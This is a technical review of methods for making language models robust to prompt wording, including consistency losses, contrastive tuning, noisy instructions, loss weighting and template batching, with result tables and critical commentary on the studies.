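Consistency regularization adds a penalty to the loss when a model responds differently to two versions of a request. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, developed a method of this kind, PPCL, for voice assistants. Given "wake me up at five am this week", the model had to identify the intent (set an alarm) and the details (the time and date). Training worked as follows:

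1. A program altered each request by paraphrasing it or by replacing up to three words with synonyms or similar-sounding words.
2. An automatic similarity score filtered out versions that seemed too different from the original.
3. The model processed both versions, and the program calculated the usual loss for each.
4. The program also compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible output tokens after each version.

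The total loss is

loss = λ₁ × loss on original + λ₂ × loss on altered version + λ₃ × JS(p, q)

where the λs are weights, p and q are the two sets of probabilities, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log(q ÷ m), with m = (p + q) ÷ 2

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 after a command and 0.6 after a question, with the rest on "positive" in both cases. The divergence is about 0.06. It would be zero if both probabilities were 0.6 or if both were 0.1, so the penalty can be zero even when the model gives the wrong answer to both prompts. The two ordinary losses push the model towards the right answer.

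The table shows how much of LLaMA-7B's accuracy at identifying intents was lost when the test requests were altered, relative to its accuracy on the originals:

| Training | Synonyms | Paraphrases | Similar-sounding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 13.9% | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Divergence penalty only | 12.1% | 7.8% | 15.7% |
| 3,000–6,000 altered requests, no penalty | 5.6% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
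| The same altered requests with the penalty (PPCL) | 3.7% | 3.7% | 8.7% |
| About 50,000 altered requests, no penalty | 4.0% | 3.7% | 9.0% |

Most of the improvement came from training on altered requests. Adding the penalty helped further, but training on a larger set of altered requests without the penalty worked about as well, so PPCL's main advantage here was that it needed less data.

### Pulling paraphrases together inside the model

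Contrastive tuning works on the model's hidden states instead of its output probabilities. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, introduced a version called CoIN. For each training example, they took the hidden state h at the last token of the instruction, input and answer together. They then compared it with two kinds of alternative:

- h⁺, from a paraphrased instruction with the same input and answer
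- h⁻, from the same instruction with a different input and answer

The comparison uses cosine similarity (sim), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The contrastive loss is

loss = −log [e^(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) ÷ (e^(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(h, h⁻)/τ))]

where the sum covers all the different inputs in the batch. Yan and colleagues set τ to 0.05, which makes small differences in similarity count heavily. If the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 and a single different input has 0.8, the loss is about 0.13. If the two similarities are swapped, it rises to about 2.13. Training therefore moves paraphrases closer together than different inputs. Yan and colleagues added this to the usual loss, because too much weight on the contrastive part damaged the model's ability to write answers.

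In tests on Alpaca with new instructions for tasks in the training data, CoIN raised accuracy from 63.1% to 67.5% when a program had replaced words in the instructions, but only from 67.9% to 69.4% when the instructions were paraphrases. The baseline was ordinary tuning on the same data. The gain was smallest for paraphrases, the kind of change most like switching from a command to a question.

### Training on damaged instructions

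In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) kept the usual loss but corrupted the instructions in the training data, hoping that models would stop relying on exact phrasings. A program deleted common function words such as "the", or shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelled words, usually affecting about a quarter of the instruction. It left the inputs and target responses unchanged.

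The researchers tuned four base models on about 123,000 examples, with between none and all of the instructions damaged. They then tested them on MMLU with five worked examples in each prompt. When all the test instructions were damaged too, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned on damaged instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 61.2% |
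| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80.5% | 80.6% |

Only the gain for the 70-billion-parameter Llama clearly exceeds the variation between runs. Even for that model, most of the loss from damaged test instructions remained after tuning on damaged instructions, since the tuned model scored 78.6% when the test instructions were clean.

The results on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, look wrong. The Llama-3.1-70B model tuned on clean instructions scored 82.3% with clean test instructions, 13.7% when a quarter of them were damaged, and 47.5% when all were damaged. More damage should not raise accuracy so much. Perhaps the scores for the partly damaged tests were calculated by counting correct answers only on the damaged items but dividing by the size of the whole test set.

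Some of the damage also changed the instruction's meaning. One training instruction, to rewrite a paragraph in a "shorter, easier to understand form", became a request for "a new, easier to understand it". The target response was still a shorter paragraph, so the model learned to shorten text without being told to. This could teach a model to guess the task from the input, which is different from learning that two phrasings mean the same thing.

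### Counting the instruction in the loss

Another approach is to train the model to predict the instruction as well as the response. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, called this instruction modelling and gave both parts equal weight. With one dataset of long instructions and short responses, it raised Llama-2-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model, as scored by an AI judge, from 4.4% to 9.8%. With LIMA, a set of about 1,000 examples with long responses, it made almost no difference. They attribute the gains to less overfitting, because predicting the instruction makes it harder for a model to memorize short responses. They measured benchmark performance but did not test sensitivity to wording.

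*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* generalizes this with separate weights for the prompt and the response:

loss = −[λₚ × Σ log p(prompt token) + λᵣ × Σ log p(response token)] ÷ N

Each probability depends on all the earlier tokens, and N is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. The usual loss sets the prompt weight λₚ to 0 and the response weight λᵣ to 1, while instruction modelling sets both to 1. Suppose the log-probabilities add up to −6 for the prompt and −1 for the response. With λₚ = 0.4 and λᵣ = 0.6, the prompt contributes 2.4 to the sum and the response contributes 0.6. The prompt can therefore make up most of the loss even when its weight is modest.

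The researchers tried 35 pairs of prompt and response weights with five base models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and three datasets, for a total of 525 training runs. The weights with the best benchmark scores averaged 0.20 to 0.36 for the prompt and 0.49 to 0.60 for the response, depending on the dataset. The best pair improved on the usual loss's score by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. But the researchers chose each best pair using the same benchmarks, so a developer who had to choose the weights in advance would probably gain less.

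The study also measured sensitivity with POSIX, which compares the probabilities of a model's responses after different phrasings. The usual loss gave the lowest sensitivity in only 1 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. This is weak evidence against it, because the study compared 35 pairs of weights, and any one pair would be expected to rank first less than once in 15 by chance. The better evidence is that lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity.

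However, lower response weights also make the model learn less from the responses, and a model can have a low POSIX because its output depends little on the request. The researchers recommend a moderate response weight as a compromise between performance and sensitivity. They suggest that the usual loss may weaken a model's understanding of instructions, because training with it lowered the probability the model assigned to the prompts themselves. The weighted loss does not compare two phrasings, so any effect on sensitivity to wording is indirect.

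### A controlled comparison

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared the batch schemes with PPCL and CoIN. They trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task, such as natural language inference and working out what a pronoun refers to. The templates came from PromptSource. For a question about why someone could not see a cinema screen, one template included the question "What's the best option?", another used the command "Select the most plausible cause", and a third ended with "Help me pick the more plausible option". The templates differed in layout and amount of explanation as well as in grammatical mood.

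For each test dataset, the researchers recorded the average score across templates and the scores with the best and worst ones. The table gives the average and worst-template scores on ROUGE-L, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| Shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
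| All templates in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| One template per batch | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

Training with several templates helped the two small models. With one template per batch, Llama3.2-1B's worst-template score rose from 0.210 to 0.363. Longer training alone does not explain this gain, because five passes through the single-template data raised the score only to 0.242. For Llama3.1-8B, however, every method except CoIN lowered the worst-template score.

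PPCL and CoIN rarely did better than the simple batch schemes. CoIN had the highest average on Qwen3-8B, but by only 0.005. Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend one template per batch or shuffled batches. The choice between batch schemes is less clear than the choice between simple and complex methods. Putting all templates in one batch gave slightly higher worst-template scores on both small models, but lower best-template scores. In a separate analysis of largely the same experiments, Sadrieh preferred shuffling.

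Scores still depended heavily on wording with every method. Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst templates was 40% to 57% of the average score, depending on the method. For example, when Llama3.2-1B was trained with one template per batch, the best template scored 0.634 and the worst 0.363, a gap of 51% of the average.

Part of this gap may come from the form of the answer rather than its content. When the researchers had Qwen3-8B rank the possible answers instead of writing one, the gap with one template per batch fell from 0.298 to 0.068. But the model's accuracy when ranking was only about 50%, so ranking may have been a poor measure of its ability. Most of the test tasks had short answers, and the comparison may have turned out differently for open-ended requests.

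### Conflicting gradients

Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that templates interfere with each other when they share a batch. Suppose a model has two parameters. To answer better after the command, it should change them by +4 and +3, and to answer better after the question, by +4 and −1. The templates agree on the first parameter and disagree on the second:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
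| Change for the command | +4 | +3 |
| Change for the question | +4 | −1 |
| Average change | +4 | +1 |

The average keeps all of the shared change but only a third of the change to the second parameter that the command requires, and it moves that parameter in the wrong direction for the question. In the two Llama models, at least two templates pushed 57% and 64% of the trained parameters in opposite directions. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which are probably closer to the surface wording of the prompt.

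These percentages are much lower than chance would predict. If five templates each pushed every parameter up or down at random, at least two would disagree on 94% of the parameters (1 − 2 × (½)⁵).

It is also unclear why separate batches would solve the problem. In the example, applying the command's change and then the question's moves the parameters by +8 and +2, twice the average change. Results can differ in real training because the gradients change after every update, but the comparison does not show that this explains the advantage of separate batches.

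Sadrieh tested the idea more directly with a method called Prompt-TIES. For each parameter, it finds the direction with the greater total support and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, it would drop the −1 and change the parameters by +4 and +3. On the two small models, this roughly halved how much the score on a single example varied between templates, which suggests that the conflicts contribute to sensitivity. Its scores on the worst template were not the highest, and the reduction in variation disappeared in the 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Greater consistency could also mean worse answers, since Prompt-TIES was wrong with every template on one question that the shuffled model had sometimes answered correctly.

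### Why the added losses did not generalize

PPCL and CoIN both changed what their losses were designed to change. CoIN brought the representations of paraphrases much closer together at the last token of the answer, where its loss applies, but it had little or no advantage at the last token of the prompt, where the model starts writing. The model had learned to group paraphrases once the correct answer was already in the text, which doesn't help users when the model still has to produce that answer.

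Sadrieh tried applying the contrastive loss at the end of the prompt on the two small models. The hidden states of paraphrases moved much closer together at that position, but the average score stayed almost the same for Llama3.2-1B and fell by 4.4 points (on a 100-point scale) for Qwen3-0.6B. Similar hidden states may therefore accompany good performance without causing it.

PPCL made Llama3.2-1B's predictions more consistent across templates than any other method did, but only on the kinds of task in the training data. On new tasks, the model's predictions varied more across templates with PPCL than with any other method, including single-template training.

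This comparison covers only one method of each type, and Sadrieh and Štefánik did not adjust CoIN's original settings for the new models, so other versions may do better. None of the studies in this section reports results separately for commands, questions and statements, so a method could improve results overall but still do poorly on one of these forms.

### Evidence from larger models

Little of this evidence comes from models with more than 8 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues also tested instruction modelling on a 13-billion-parameter model. Qiang and colleagues tuned models with up to 30 billion parameters, but used PPCL only on the 7-billion-parameter one. Only Alajrami and colleagues measured robustness in models of about 70 billion parameters. They tested two and found a clear gain in one and almost none in the other.

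It is therefore unknown whether PPCL, CoIN or weighted losses would help a current leading model. The results for Llama3.1-8B suggest that the benefits could be smaller for a model that already performs well with its worst template, but a larger model might be better at learning what different phrasings have in common.

### Distinctions that training should preserve

Training a model to treat phrasings alike is risky if some mean different things. Qiang and colleagues give an example, though they don't present it as a problem. Their program paraphrased "create an alarm for today at ten am" as "set a reminder for today at ten am". Before PPCL, the model put the paraphrase in the calendar category, which they counted as an error. After PPCL, it set an alarm, which they counted as a success. But someone who asks for a reminder may want a silent note in a calendar, so the training may have removed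 a useful distinction.

CoIN's negative examples keep the instruction the same and change the input, so they teach the model to distinguish between two reviews, for example, but not between two requests about the same review. Yan and colleagues chose this design because hidden states for different tasks were already far apart. That may be true of translation and classification, but "suggest a change" and "make a change" are much closer.

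Sadrieh and Štefánik removed templates that changed the task, and a model that ignored its instructions altogether would have done badly on their test datasets. Benchmarks such as IFEval, which the study of weighted losses used, also check whether a model follows specific rules. But none of these studies tests whether a model still distinguishes similar instructions with different meanings. A suitable test would mix both kinds of pair:

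| First instruction | Second instruction | Should the action change? |
|---|---|---|
| Change this function. | Can you change this function? | No |
| Suggest a change to this function. | Change this function. | Yes |
| Report the bugs. | Report only the serious bugs. | Yes |
| Create an alarm for ten. | Set a reminder for ten. | Probably |

Suppose training raises the share of pairs of equivalent prompts that the model treats alike from 80% to 95%, but lowers the share of pairs with different meanings that it handles correctly from 90% to 70%. A test of paraphrases alone would show only the improvement. Developers could also use both kinds of pairs in training. For CoIN, they could use "Change this function" as a negative example for "Suggest a change to this function", with the same code in both prompts. For PPCL, people could check which paraphrases ask for the same action before the penalty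 pushes the model to treat them alike.
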